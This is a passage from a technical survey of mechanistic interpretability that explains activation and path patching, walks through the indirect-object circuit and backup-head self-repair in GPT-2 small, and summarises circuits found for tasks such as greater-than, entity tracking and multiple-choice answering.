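Restoring A has no effect in the first circuit because B is still corrupted, and corrupting A has no effect in the second because B is still clean. A researcher who tests components one at a time, and only restores them or only corrupts them, can miss two thirds of one of these circuits.

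Their longer example is an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Restoring the head's clean output doesn't produce "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron's clean output does, because that output was computed from both words, even though the neuron is only part of the circuit. Patching corrupted activations into the clean run finds the head, the neuron and the vectors for both words.

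A successful sufficiency test identifies a cross-section of the circuit, meaning a set of components through which the relevant information passes at some stage. It doesn't identify the earlier components that produced this information. An unsuccessful test is even weaker evidence. In the Nobel example, restoring the head leaves the output unchanged even though the head carries half of the relevant information. This is a counterexample to the claim in *PatchLens* (2026) that if the output is unchanged after the patch, the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

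*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (2025) takes a fall in the score for one reading of an idiom as a sign that the component is necessary for that reading. This is the usual interpretation, but the size of the fall depends on what replaces the component's output. If the replacement comes from a corrupted prompt with its own right answer, such as "John and Mary … Mary", it may push the model towards that answer. The score can then fall further than it would if the information were merely missing. Outputs from an ABC prompt avoid this problem because they do not push the model towards either of the original names.

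### Path patching

Patching one head can affect every later component, so the result doesn't distinguish between two cases described by Heimersheim and Nanda. In the first, head A affects the answer only through head B. In the second, A affects the answer directly, and B reads A's output and strengthens or weakens that effect. Path patching separates these cases by changing only what A sends to B.

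Wang and colleagues introduced the technique in the IOI paper. For the connection from A to B, their procedure has four runs:

```
run 1, IOI prompt:   save every head's output and record the score
run 2, ABC prompt:   save every head's output
run 3, IOI prompt:   give A its output from run 2
                     hold all other heads at their outputs from run 1
                     recompute the MLP layers
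                     save the input that B would now receive
run 4, IOI prompt:   give B the input saved in run 3
                     recompute everything after B and record the score

effect of A → B   =  score in run 1 − score in run 4
```

Holding the other heads fixed in the third run prevents the change from reaching B through them. In the fourth run, A has its normal output again, and only B receives the altered input. Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 prompt pairs.

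B's input can be its queries, keys or values, and testing these separately shows which kind of composition connects the two heads. B can also be the final residual stream, in which case the experiment measures A's direct effect on the logits. This differs slightly from direct logit attribution because, in the procedure above, A's altered output can also pass through later MLP layers, a route that direct logit attribution excludes.

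Wang and colleagues tested whether a path was necessary by putting corrupted values into a clean run. The Northeastern course teaches the opposite version, which tests whether the path from component A to component B is sufficient to restore the answer. The student runs the corrupted prompt and replaces only A's contribution to B with its clean value.

Testing every pair of heads by hand would be impractical, so Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits. They first tested all 144 heads for a direct effect on the logits and found a handful in the last layers. They then looked for heads that affect the queries of those heads, and continued towards the input. Other researchers have since automated much of this search. *The Same But Different* (2024) calls path patching the most standard and widely accepted technique in the field, but adds that on its own it only identifies important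 heads. To explain what the heads do, researchers still need evidence such as attention patterns and the copying test.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended path patching to claims about any number of paths. In a network with two layers, f0 and f1, each of which adds its output to the stream, there are four paths from input to output:

```
output = f1( f0(x3) + x2 ) + f0(x1) + x0
```

Normally x0, x1, x2 and x3 are all the same prompt. Suppose a researcher claims that the second layer makes no use of the first layer's output. If this is true, replacing x3 with another prompt should leave the result unchanged. A claim about a larger model works in the same way. The paths that supposedly matter keep the original prompt, and all the others get a different one. The score for such a claim is

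```
share explained = 1 − (average change from replacing the other paths)
                      / (average change from replacing all the paths under study)
```

They used this to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLP layers. Attention patterns pointed to one previous-token head in the first layer and two induction heads in the second. In the simplest account, the induction heads get their keys from the previous-token head, and their queries and values directly from the tokens. This account explained only 28.2 percent of the two heads' effect on how well the model predicted ordinary web text.

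The researchers then added paths in three steps:

| Addition to the account | Share explained |
|---|---|
| None | 28.2% |
| Induction heads also read what other first-layer heads write about the same tokens | 48.6% |
| Matching can use several recent tokens instead of one | 55.2% |
| One of the two heads also copies earlier words that tend to recur, whatever came before them | 73.5% |

Attention patterns led to the right heads and suggested some of the additions. But only the measurement showed that the simple account left out most of what those heads do on ordinary text.

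Even a high share shows only that the listed paths are sufficient. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compare this to a vote among identical voters. A bare majority reproduces the result every time, so someone who found only that majority would get a perfect score but miss almost half of the voters.

### Guidance on patching practice

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with large parts of the model and moving to smaller ones. On a fourteen-token prompt, patching the residual stream of GPT-2 small at each layer and position takes 168 experiments and indicates where the relevant information is at each stage. Patching each head separately at each position takes 2,016, so it makes sense to patch heads only at the layers and positions that mattered in the first round. Path patching comes last, when few enough heads remain to test the connections between them.

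Their advice comes mostly from their own experience with the technique. Zhang and Nanda tested several of the choices experimentally, including the one between word replacement and noise. In one experiment, they studied how GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, completes facts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". With noise, the effect of patching MLP layers peaked clearly around layer 16, where it was two to five times as large as with word replacement, which showed no obvious peak there.

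This disagreement does not show which method is right, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, replacement gave the more concentrated result. The evidence against noise is stronger for IOI, where Zhang and Nanda could compare their results with a known circuit. Head 0.10, in the first layer, normally helps detect the repeated name, but with noise it appeared to harm performance. They also restored the group of heads that directs the copying heads to the right name. This recovered the full logit difference after name replacement (a share of 1.04), but only 0.49 of it after noise. If noise had only removed the identity of the repeated name, restoring these heads should have worked about as well in both cases.

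Zhang and Nanda also tested patching several neighbouring layers at once. On the factual prompts, patching five MLP layers together gave a peak 1.75 times as high as the sum of their separate effects. The layers may do something together that none can do alone, or patching them together may stop corrupted information from entering between them. Either way, the result applies to the whole group and can't be assigned to its middle layer. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and trying groups only if the individual effects are small.

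They tested only putting clean values into corrupted runs, on models of up to six billion parameters. Their study provides no comparable evidence about the best way to test necessity.

Even with the recommended settings, patching each head once does not recover the whole IOI circuit. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the second "John" with "Mary" and scored the logit difference, they detected one of the three copying heads, three of the four heads that direct them, and one of the two main induction heads. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's. Every head they detected was in the published circuit. They concluded that Wang and colleagues had needed both path patching and extensive manual inspection to find the rest, and they advise repeating the experiment with different words corrupted.

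## The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small, step by step

Wang and colleagues found the IOI circuit by working backwards from the logits. They used path patching to find the heads that directly feed some part of the model they had already identified, examined those heads' attention patterns and outputs to work out what the heads do, and then repeated both steps.

Their account is easier to follow with the positions numbered:

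```
 1     2     3    4     5     6   7    8      9  10    11    12  13     14
 When  John  and  Mary  went  to  the  store  ,  John  gave  a   drink  to
```

The model has to bring "Mary" from position 4 to position 14 and avoid "John", which occurs at positions 2 and 10. Position 3, the word after the first "John", also matters.

### Heads that write a name

The first experiment measured each head's direct effect on the logits at position 14. Wang and colleagues replaced what each head sends straight to the output with its value from an ABC prompt, which has three different names and so no right answer. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Replacing the output of head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the logit difference, so these heads normally push the answer towards "Mary". Wang and colleagues called these three heads, which are the copying heads from the previous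 section, name movers.

Replacing the output of heads 10.7 and 11.10 unexpectedly raised the logit difference. These two heads, mentioned earlier, lower the score of the name they attend to, and Wang and colleagues called them negative name movers. When they reversed the sign of the heads' output and repeated the copying test, the attended name was among the top five tokens 98 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for an average head. Without the two heads, the logit difference of the finished circuit rises from about 3.1 to 4.07.

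Wang and colleagues speculated that training produces these heads, which work against the right answer, because they make the model less confident. Training penalises confident mistakes heavily, so such heads could help on average while doing harm on IOI. The two heads also lowered the score of the correct next token on repeated sequences of random tokens, so their effect is not limited to names. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) later explained head 10.7 as a general suppressor of words that the model is about to repeat from the text.

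### What steers the name movers to "Mary"

A name mover copies whatever name it attends to, so the choice between Mary and John depends on where it attends. Earlier heads could influence a name mover through its queries, keys or values. Wang and colleagues set aside the values because the name movers seemed simply to copy the token they attend to, and the keys because the names come so early in the sentence that their keys probably contain little about the task.

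A stronger version of this argument applies to the choice between "Mary" and the first "John". Heads can't attend to later positions, so nothing at position 2 or 4 can depend on "John" occurring again at position 10. That information has to reach the name movers through their queries, which they compute at position 14.

Path patching into those queries picked out heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. When Wang and colleagues patched all four connections at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers called these four the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

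The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", and they could steer the name movers away from John by name or by place. To separate these possibilities, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a changed sentence, saved the outputs of the four heads, and put them into the run on the original sentence. For example, "Mary and John … John" repeats the same name as the original, but the first mention of that name is now in the other place. In the table, Alice and Bob stand for unrelated names:

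| Names in the sentence that supplied the outputs | Repeated name | Place of its first mention | Logit difference, Mary − John |
|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … John (original) | John | first | 3.55 |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | unrelated | first | 2.45 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Mary | first | 1.77 |
| Mary and John … John | John | second | −0.99 |
| Alice and Bob … Bob | unrelated | second | −1.96 |
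| John and Mary … Mary | Mary | second | −3.16 |

A simple sum reproduces these results with an average error of 7 percent of the original logit difference:

```
logit difference ≈ 2.31 × place + 0.99 × name

place:  1 if it matches the original, −1 if reversed
name:   1 if it matches the original, 0 if unrelated, −1 if reversed
```

The S-inhibition heads therefore carry information about both the name and its position, and position affects the prediction more than twice as much as the name does. When both are reversed, the model predicts "John" over "Mary" by almost as large a margin as it normally predicts "Mary" over "John".

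It is less clear how the model represents the place. Wang and colleagues took the heads' outputs from sentences with a longer opening, which moved both mentions of John by the same amount. The logit difference hardly changed (3.57, compared with 3.56), so the heads do not seem to pass on an absolute position such as "position 2". Wang and colleagues think the heads pass on the distance between the two mentions, but the result would also fit a cruder signal that only indicates whether the first or second name was repeated.

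### What feeds the S-inhibition heads

The S-inhibition heads barely attend to the first "John", so they must get its position from other heads. Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the S-inhibition heads' queries, keys and values, and found that the values mattered most. Four heads had a significant effect through the values, all acting at position 10, the second "John".

Heads 0.1 and 3.0, which Wang and colleagues called duplicate token heads, attend from the second "John" back to the first. On a sequence of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100, these two were among the three heads that attended most strongly to the previous occurrence of the current token.

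Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "and", the word after the first "John". This is the attention pattern of an induction head. Both heads were among the five with the strongest induction pattern on the random sequences, and both raised the logit of the token that had followed the current token's earlier occurrence.

The kind of induction head that Elhage and colleagues described depends on a previous-token head, which records at each position which token came before it. To look for such heads, Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the induction heads' keys at position 3, and found heads 2.2 and 4.11. On random text, these two heads attend to the preceding token more strongly than any others do.

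An induction head normally promotes the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, which in this sentence would be "and". In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads instead use the induction heads' output to locate the first "John". Wang and colleagues did not establish how this works. For lack of time, they also omitted checks on the weights of the duplicate token and induction heads that would have confirmed the proposed mechanisms.

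They tested whether the duplicate token and induction heads are the source of the position information by patching in these heads' outputs from sentences in which the repeated name was first mentioned in the other position. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88 percent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves did. Outputs from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8 percent of that effect. So these heads supply the position of the first "John" but very little information about which name it is. The S-inhibition heads can presumably get the name directly from position 10, since the token there is "John".

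Three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, affect the answer through the S-inhibition heads' keys. Their attention patterns are less clear. Head 5.8, for example, puts less than 10 percent of its attention on "and". Wang and colleagues classed 0.10 as a "fuzzy" duplicate token head and the others as "fuzzy" induction heads, and suggested that all three amplify the information about place. These classifications seem to be among the least certain in the circuit.

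### The algorithm on one sentence

Wang and colleagues describe what the circuit does as an algorithm in three steps:

1. Find all the names so far: John, Mary, John.
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once, which leaves Mary.
3. Output the name that is left.

According to their account, the heads carry this out on the store sentence as follows:

1. At position 3, the previous token heads mark "and" as the word that follows "John".
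2. At position 10, the duplicate token heads find the first "John" and the induction heads find the marked "and". Both groups add information about where John was first mentioned.
3. At position 14, the S-inhibition heads attend to position 10 and bring over John's name and the place of its first mention.
4. Also at position 14, the name movers use this information in their queries. They attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output, and the negative name movers cancel part of the increase.

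The three-step version describes the circuit's result better than its process. The circuit reduces the attention that John's positions would otherwise get, so Mary gets more, without any head making a list of names or deleting one from it.

These steps involve 18 heads. The remaining eight, the backup name movers, came to light only when Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. The whole circuit then consists of:

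| Class | Heads | Where they act | Attend mainly to | Proposed role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "and" | first "John" | mark "and" as following John |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" | detect the repetition and locate the first mention |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "and" | do the same by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" | steer the name movers away from John |
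| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" | copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" | lower the score of that name |
| Backup name mover | 9.0 and 9.7; 10.1, 10.2, 10.6 and 10.10; 11.2 and 11.9 | final "to" | varies | supply the name when the name movers are missing |

By itself, with the other heads replaced by averages, the circuit reaches 87 percent of the full model's logit difference.

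### The backup name movers

Most classes contain several heads that do much the same thing, so Wang and colleagues checked whether they had missed any name movers. They knocked out the three they had found all at once, expecting the model to fail, but the logit difference fell by only 5 percent.

They then repeated the first experiment on the damaged model and looked for heads with a direct effect on the logits. Several heads that had contributed little before were now the main contributors. Both negative name movers also did less harm than before, and 10.7 now slightly favoured the right name.

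Path patching found the name movers because it holds the other heads fixed while measuring a direct effect, so those heads could not compensate. If Wang and colleagues had started by knocking out the likely heads and watching the score, they might have concluded that the name movers hardly mattered.

Before the knockout, only four of the eight backup heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behaved much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attended equally to both names and copied both. Head 11.2 attended more to the first "John" and copied it, while 9.7 attended to the second "John" and lowered that name's score. Wang and colleagues selected the heads that were not already in another class and whose direct effect after the knockout was above 2 percent, and they describe this selection as arbitrary.

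Two of the eight backup name movers, heads 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have responded to the knockout. They are in the same layer as the earliest name movers, so they receive their input before any name mover has acted, and the knockout doesn't change their outputs. They qualified because the selection measured how much a head contributed after the knockout, which includes what it already contributed before.

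Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout might explain the compensation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network at each training step, which could favour models that still work when parts are missing. The researchers did not know whether compensation would also happen in other models or on other tasks.

### Self-repair in other models

It also happens elsewhere, and dropout is not necessary for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. On each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on another prompt and measured how the direct contributions of the later layers changed.

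In McGrath and colleagues' examples, a single later attention layer increased its contribution to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. McGrath and colleagues showed that self-repair can arise without dropout and concluded that this disproved the dropout hypothesis, but dropout could still have strengthened self-repair in GPT-2 small.

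Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, moved from narrow tasks to ordinary text and from whole layers to single heads. They define self-repair as the part of a head's lost contribution that fails to appear in the output:

```
self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect
```

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the right token, and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for individual heads in several families of models, on up to a million tokens of text. Many heads in the later layers showed it on average, but it was rarely complete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

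Part of the effect comes from the arithmetic of normalisation. Before the unembedding, the model divides the final vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and all the remaining contributions grow:

```
change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect
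```

S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it. If S/S′ is 1.02 and the original logit is 15, the first term alone adds back 0.3 to the logit. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but they call this a rough indication. This part of the recovery happens without another component taking over the head's function.

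They also found neurons in later MLP layers that normally cancel part of a head's contribution and cancel less when the head is removed. The neurons responsible differ between prompts. In one model, no single neuron ranked among the top ten for repair on more than 16 percent of the tokens they examined.

### Do the backup heads switch on?

The name "backup" suggests that these heads sit idle until something fails. Later measurements on IOI make that doubtful.

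The backup heads account for only part of the compensation. McDougall and colleagues knocked out the three name movers and compared the contribution of every later head before and after. The two negative name movers produced 39 percent of the total change. These heads respond to the name that earlier parts of the model are promoting, so they suppress "Mary" less when the name movers stop promoting it. McDougall and colleagues found that the backup heads use a different mechanism.

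Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the backups more directly. Removing the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the combined direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise mattered, they removed the name movers again but held the backup heads at their normal outputs. The logit difference then fell by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the change in these heads helps preserve the answer.

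Gong and colleagues also tested whether a search could find the backups without being given the answer. They measured the effect of ablating each head with the name movers present and again with them removed, then ranked the heads by how much the effect grew. The ranking placed a random backup head above a random other head about 94 percent of the time. The best method they tried that used only the intact model reached 67 percent. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the ranking's figure fell to 40 percent, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. Normalisation does not explain this, because the effect of ablating the backups still grew about 80 percent as much when Gong and colleagues held normalisation constant.

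They describe the backup heads as dormant, but their figures show these heads contributing 0.57 before anything was removed. Rushing and Nanda had already seen backup heads moving names in more general text. When they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names. In their view, the stream contains some cue that a name is needed, the name movers respond to it first, and their output removes the cue, so knocking out the name movers leaves the cue for later heads.

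This fits what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer updates the stream's current guess at the answer to reduce the remaining error. They admit that the hypothesis can't be a complete explanation. Previous-token and induction heads, for example, don't seem to have backups, although the evidence for this is anecdotal.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on at all. They point out that an ablation tests only one altered value, so it can't distinguish a component that activates after a failure from one that always responds in proportion to its input. They therefore changed the signal by degrees. Most of their experiments used four larger models that judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, they identified one or two neurons that carry about half of the preference for the right verdict. They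 then moved the activation of these neurons in steps from its normal value towards its value on the opposite statement, and measured the contribution of later components at each step:

```
contribution of a component = own + γ × λ

λ = 1:   normal signal
λ = 0:   halfway between the two statements
λ = −1:  the opposite statement's signal
```

Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of later components change roughly linearly with the strength of the main signal. A component that switches on would instead contribute a constant amount until the signal fell past some point, and more after that. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, which means that they contribute more towards the right verdict as the main signal weakens. On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could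 reach showed the same roughly linear relationship, all with negative slopes.

The gradual response also agrees with Gong and colleagues, who found that the backups contributed more as they removed more of the name movers. But the evidence that all self-repair works this way is thinner. Ahmad and colleagues chose the components in the larger models because their outputs promote or suppress words about truth, and three of the ten IOI heads did not fit. They also acknowledge that their test shows a smooth response but doesn't rule out other smooth curves.

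A small drop after an ablation can mean that the component matters little or that backups made up for its loss. This ambiguity exists whether the backups switch on after the ablation or were responding all along. Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about it, since researchers looking for a circuit only have to identify which components matter, and a few usually matter far more than the rest. They expect mistakes mainly with borderline components, or on narrow tasks where the repair happens to be nearly complete, as it is in IOI.

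### A prediction from the circuit

If the model finds the answer by detecting which name occurs twice, repeating the other name as well should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by putting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The share of prompts on which the model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one rose from 0.7 percent to 23.4 percent.

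The extra sentence might have distracted the model for some other reason, so they also ran a control in which the same sentence mentioned John. John then appeared three times and Mary once. The model did slightly better than on the original prompts, with a logit difference of 3.64 and an error rate of only 0.4 percent. This rules out prompt length and the interruption as explanations.

The result supports the claim that the model relies on repetition. It supports the claims about particular heads less strongly, because anyone who suspected that the model looks for a repeated name could have predicted the result. Wang and colleagues concede that, with enough effort, people could have found these prompts without the circuit, although one of them came up with the idea after about an hour's thought.

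The model also does better on these prompts than the three-step algorithm would. Because both names are repeated, the algorithm's second step would remove both and leave nothing to output. The model still prefers "Mary" 76.6 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John". Neither the IOI prompts nor the ABC prompts contain this pattern, so the analysis doesn't cover it.

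### What the account leaves out

Wang and colleagues could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". This matters because all the information the name movers receive about John passes through that attention. Nanda went through the work with three of the researchers in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild* and published a list of further questions. They include how the model computes the distance between the two mentions, how the duplicate token heads detect a match, and whether the negative name movers help the model predict the right word on any text.

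The largest gap is the MLP layers. Wang and colleagues let these layers run normally in all their experiments on the circuit, so the 26 heads always ran with the support of 12 other components that nobody had examined. Knocking out the first MLP layer alone makes the model prefer "John", perhaps because later layers depend on it to recognise the tokens. McDougall and colleagues, for instance, treat this layer's output as the model's effective representation of each word.

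That would not explain why the model also fails when the other 11 layers are all knocked out and every attention head is left in place. The logit difference is then −1.1.

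## Circuits found for other language tasks

IOI is the best-studied task, but researchers have looked for circuits behind several others. The table lists nine, with the expected answer after the arrow.

| Task | Example | Model | Circuit size | Main mechanism | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" → 33 or later | GPT-2 small | 7 heads, 4 MLP layers | heads bring over the start year, late MLP layers raise later years | 2023 |
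| Python docstring | function with arguments load, size and file; the documentation has covered load and size → "file" | 4-layer model without MLP layers | heads linked by three levels of composition | heads locate the next argument name and copy it | 2022–23 |
| Acronym | "The Chief Executive Officer (" → "CEO" | GPT-2 small | 8 heads | heads copy the initial of each word in turn | 2024 |
| Gendered pronoun | "The nurse said that" → "she" or "he" | GPT-2 small | depends on the search method | components that affect the model's gender bias | 2023 |
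| Coloured objects | a blue pencil and two other objects; what colour is the pencil? → "blue" | GPT-2 medium | 28 heads | heads find the object's first mention, others copy its colour | 2023 |
| Entity tracking | "The apple is in Box F … Box F contains the" → "apple" | Llama-7B | 72 heads | heads pass on the box's place in the list, others fetch the object | 2024 |
| Multiple choice | a question with options A to D → "C" | Chinchilla 70B | 32 heads, 13 MLP layers (last stage only) | heads attend to the right option's letter and copy it | 2023 |
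| Subject-verb agreement | "Alice" → "walks"; "Alice and Bob" → "walk" | GPT-2 small | a small share of components on simple prompts | the number of subjects decides the verb form | 2025 |
| Animacy | "The bridge was inspected by the" → a person, such as "engineer" | GPT-2 small and three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters | 1.7 to 13 percent of connections | mostly MLP layers, early and late | 2026 |

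The sizes are hard to compare. The entity-tracking figure counts only heads because the researchers left every MLP layer running, and the animacy figure counts connections instead of components. Counts can differ even for the same circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) uses published circuits to test whether AI agents can work out what the parts do. It lists 64 heads for entity tracking, where the original paper has 72, and 8 for greater-than, where the original text names 7.

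The animacy and pronoun rows come from searches that were not done by hand. For animacy, an algorithm ranked the connections. The pronoun row comes from a study of gender bias by Chintam, Beloch and colleagues (2023), which compared three methods of finding the components responsible for the bias, including an automated circuit search.

The docstring circuit has a longer chain of heads than the induction circuit. According to *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, one of its heads acts as an induction head in one part of the prompt and roughly as a previous-token head in another, so no single label fits it. Another head gets information about position from the rule that heads can attend only to the current token and earlier ones. If a head spreads its attention evenly over those tokens, each token's share is smaller at later positions, so the size of the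 share indicates the position. The researchers believed they had found most of the core mechanism, but the circuit recovered at most half of the model's performance.

Acronyms were among the behaviours Redwood had suggested. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, chose them mainly because the answer is three tokens long, while earlier circuit studies had dealt with single-token answers.

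### Greater-than

The MLP layers are the largest gap in the account of IOI, but they do most of the computation in greater-than. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, generated sentences from a template with 120 nouns for things that have a duration, such as "war" and "pilgrimage". They used only years that GPT-2's tokenizer splits in two, such as "1732", which becomes "17" and "32". A common year such as 1700 is a single token, so "17" followed by "00" never occurs in normal tokenized text.

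GPT-2 small gives most of its probability to years after the start year. The probabilities rise sharply at that point and fall 15 to 20 years later, perhaps because the events in its training text seldom lasted longer. A model that always answered "99" would get a perfect result on the usual score, so Hanna and colleagues added a second one, which subtracts the probability of the year just before the start year from that of the year just after it. GPT-2 small averaged 6 percent on this score.

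The corrupted prompts still describe a war with a start date, but the last two digits of the start year are changed to 01. A component that promotes years after the start will then promote everything after 01, including many wrong answers to the original prompt.

Hanna and colleagues then worked backwards from the logits, treating MLP layers as components alongside the heads. MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the logits. An MLP layer has no access to other positions, so attention heads have to bring the start year to the end of the sentence. Using path patching into the MLP layers, they found that head 9.1 does this for MLP layer 9, and six heads in layers 5 to 8 do it for MLP layer 8.

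These heads attend from the final "17" to the "32". When the researchers multiplied the heads' outputs by the unembedding matrix, the token with the largest increase was "32". On their own, the heads would make the model repeat the start year, which is wrong.

The MLP layers turn this signal into a preference for later years. Layers 9 and 10 raise the logits for years after the start year, and layer 11 raises them for roughly the next 50 years. Layer 8 does not separate the years this way and affects the output mainly through later layers. Replacing its direct contribution to the logits lowered the usual score by 14 percent, while replacing what it sends through the later MLP layers lowered it by 39 percent. The same replacements for layer 10 lowered the score by 56 and 16 percent, respectively.

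Hanna and colleagues also looked inside layer 10, which has 3,072 neurons. Its contribution to the logit of a year y is a sum:

```
contribution to year y = sum over neurons n of  activation_n(start year) × weight_n(y)
```

Each neuron has fixed weights on the output years. The start year changes only the neuron's activation, which can scale those weights but not shift them to different years. A single neuron therefore can't move the cutoff from 32 in one sentence to 57 in another, but several neurons together can if different ones become active for different start years. Most of the neurons had almost no effect on the task, and the ten most important ones together produced a rough version of greater-than.

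It is less clear how the neurons get the right activations. In the outputs of the relevant heads, the start years lie in order along a curve, which looks like a representation of their size. But removing the dimensions that contain the curve made little difference. Removing all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from the heads' outputs lowered the score only from 81.7 to 64.7 percent. The ordering may be a by-product of something else that the model uses.

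The experiments also don't show whether the model compares two numbers or looks up a memorised list of later years for each start year. Hanna and colleagues think the mechanism is somewhere between the two. When they gave corrupted prompts to everything outside the circuit, the circuit still scored 72.7 percent, about 89 percent of the full model's score. This shows the circuit contains most of what the task needs, but either mechanism would give that result.

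### Entity tracking

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies a task that requires the model to keep several facts apart. The prompt puts seven objects in seven boxes labeled with random letters, then asks what one box contains. Llama-7B, which has about 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, answered 66 percent of the prompts correctly. Picking one of the seven objects at random would give 14 percent.

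Prakash and colleagues put the object first ("The apple is in Box F"), so that the answer comes before the matching letter. If the list said "Box F contains the apple", an induction head could complete "Box F contains the" without keeping track of the boxes.

They used path patching to find four groups of heads. In the order in which the information moves, the groups work as follows:

1. At the first "F", one group collects information about that part of the list.
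2. At the second "F", in the question, another group attends back to the first and takes over this information.
3. A third group brings it to the last position.
4. The last group uses it in its queries, attends to "apple" and copies the word to the output.

Prakash and colleagues found that the heads carry the object's place in the list, rather than the letter or the object itself. They used pairs of prompts for which each possibility would lead to a different answer. Suppose the box in question comes first in one prompt and third in another, and all the objects differ. If the heads carry the object, patching their outputs from the second prompt into the first should make the model name the third object of the second prompt. If they carry the place, the model should name the third object of the first prompt.

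This resembles IOI, where the position of John's first mention affected the answer more than his name did. In both circuits, the last heads copy the answer directly from the word, and the earlier heads only determine where the last heads attend.

Path patching ranks heads but doesn't set a cutoff, so Prakash and colleagues first kept 90 heads and then dropped those that contributed less than 1 percent to the circuit's performance. The remaining 72 matched the full model's accuracy of 66 percent when all other heads were set to their average values. Random sets with the same number of heads at each position got almost nothing right. But every MLP layer was still running, so the result shows which heads move the information but shows little about how the model transforms it.

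Two versions of Llama-7B that were trained further on arithmetic do this task better, with an accuracy of 82 percent. In these models, the same 72 heads alone reach 72 to 73 percent, more than the whole original model. A new search in each model found about 175 heads, including most of the original circuit. The extra training seems to have strengthened and enlarged the existing circuit, even though it did not involve boxes.

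### Multiple choice in Chinchilla 70B

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the usual methods on Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 5,120 heads (64 in each of 80 layers). They used exam questions from six subjects in which the model does well. Each prompt labels four options A to D and ends just before the answer's letter.

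To answer, a model has to decide which option is correct and then find its letter. Smaller versions of Chinchilla fail at the second step, as their accuracy across the whole exam shows:

| Parameters | Right, scored by the letter | Right, scored by the text of the option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 27% |
| 7 billion | 26% | 32% |
| 70 billion | 68% | 65% |

The 7-billion-parameter version does slightly better than chance when the researchers score the text of each option, but not when it has to give the letter. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training data, not because giving the letter is inherently hard. They studied only how the large model finds the letter, not how it determines which answer is correct.

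They began with direct logit attribution and corrected it for components that raise all four letters equally:

```
net contribution = contribution to the right letter
                 − average contribution to A, B, C and D
```

The correction removes components that only help the model answer with a letter. Of the rest, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80 percent of the total positive contribution. Patching all 45 together recovered almost all of the model's performance.

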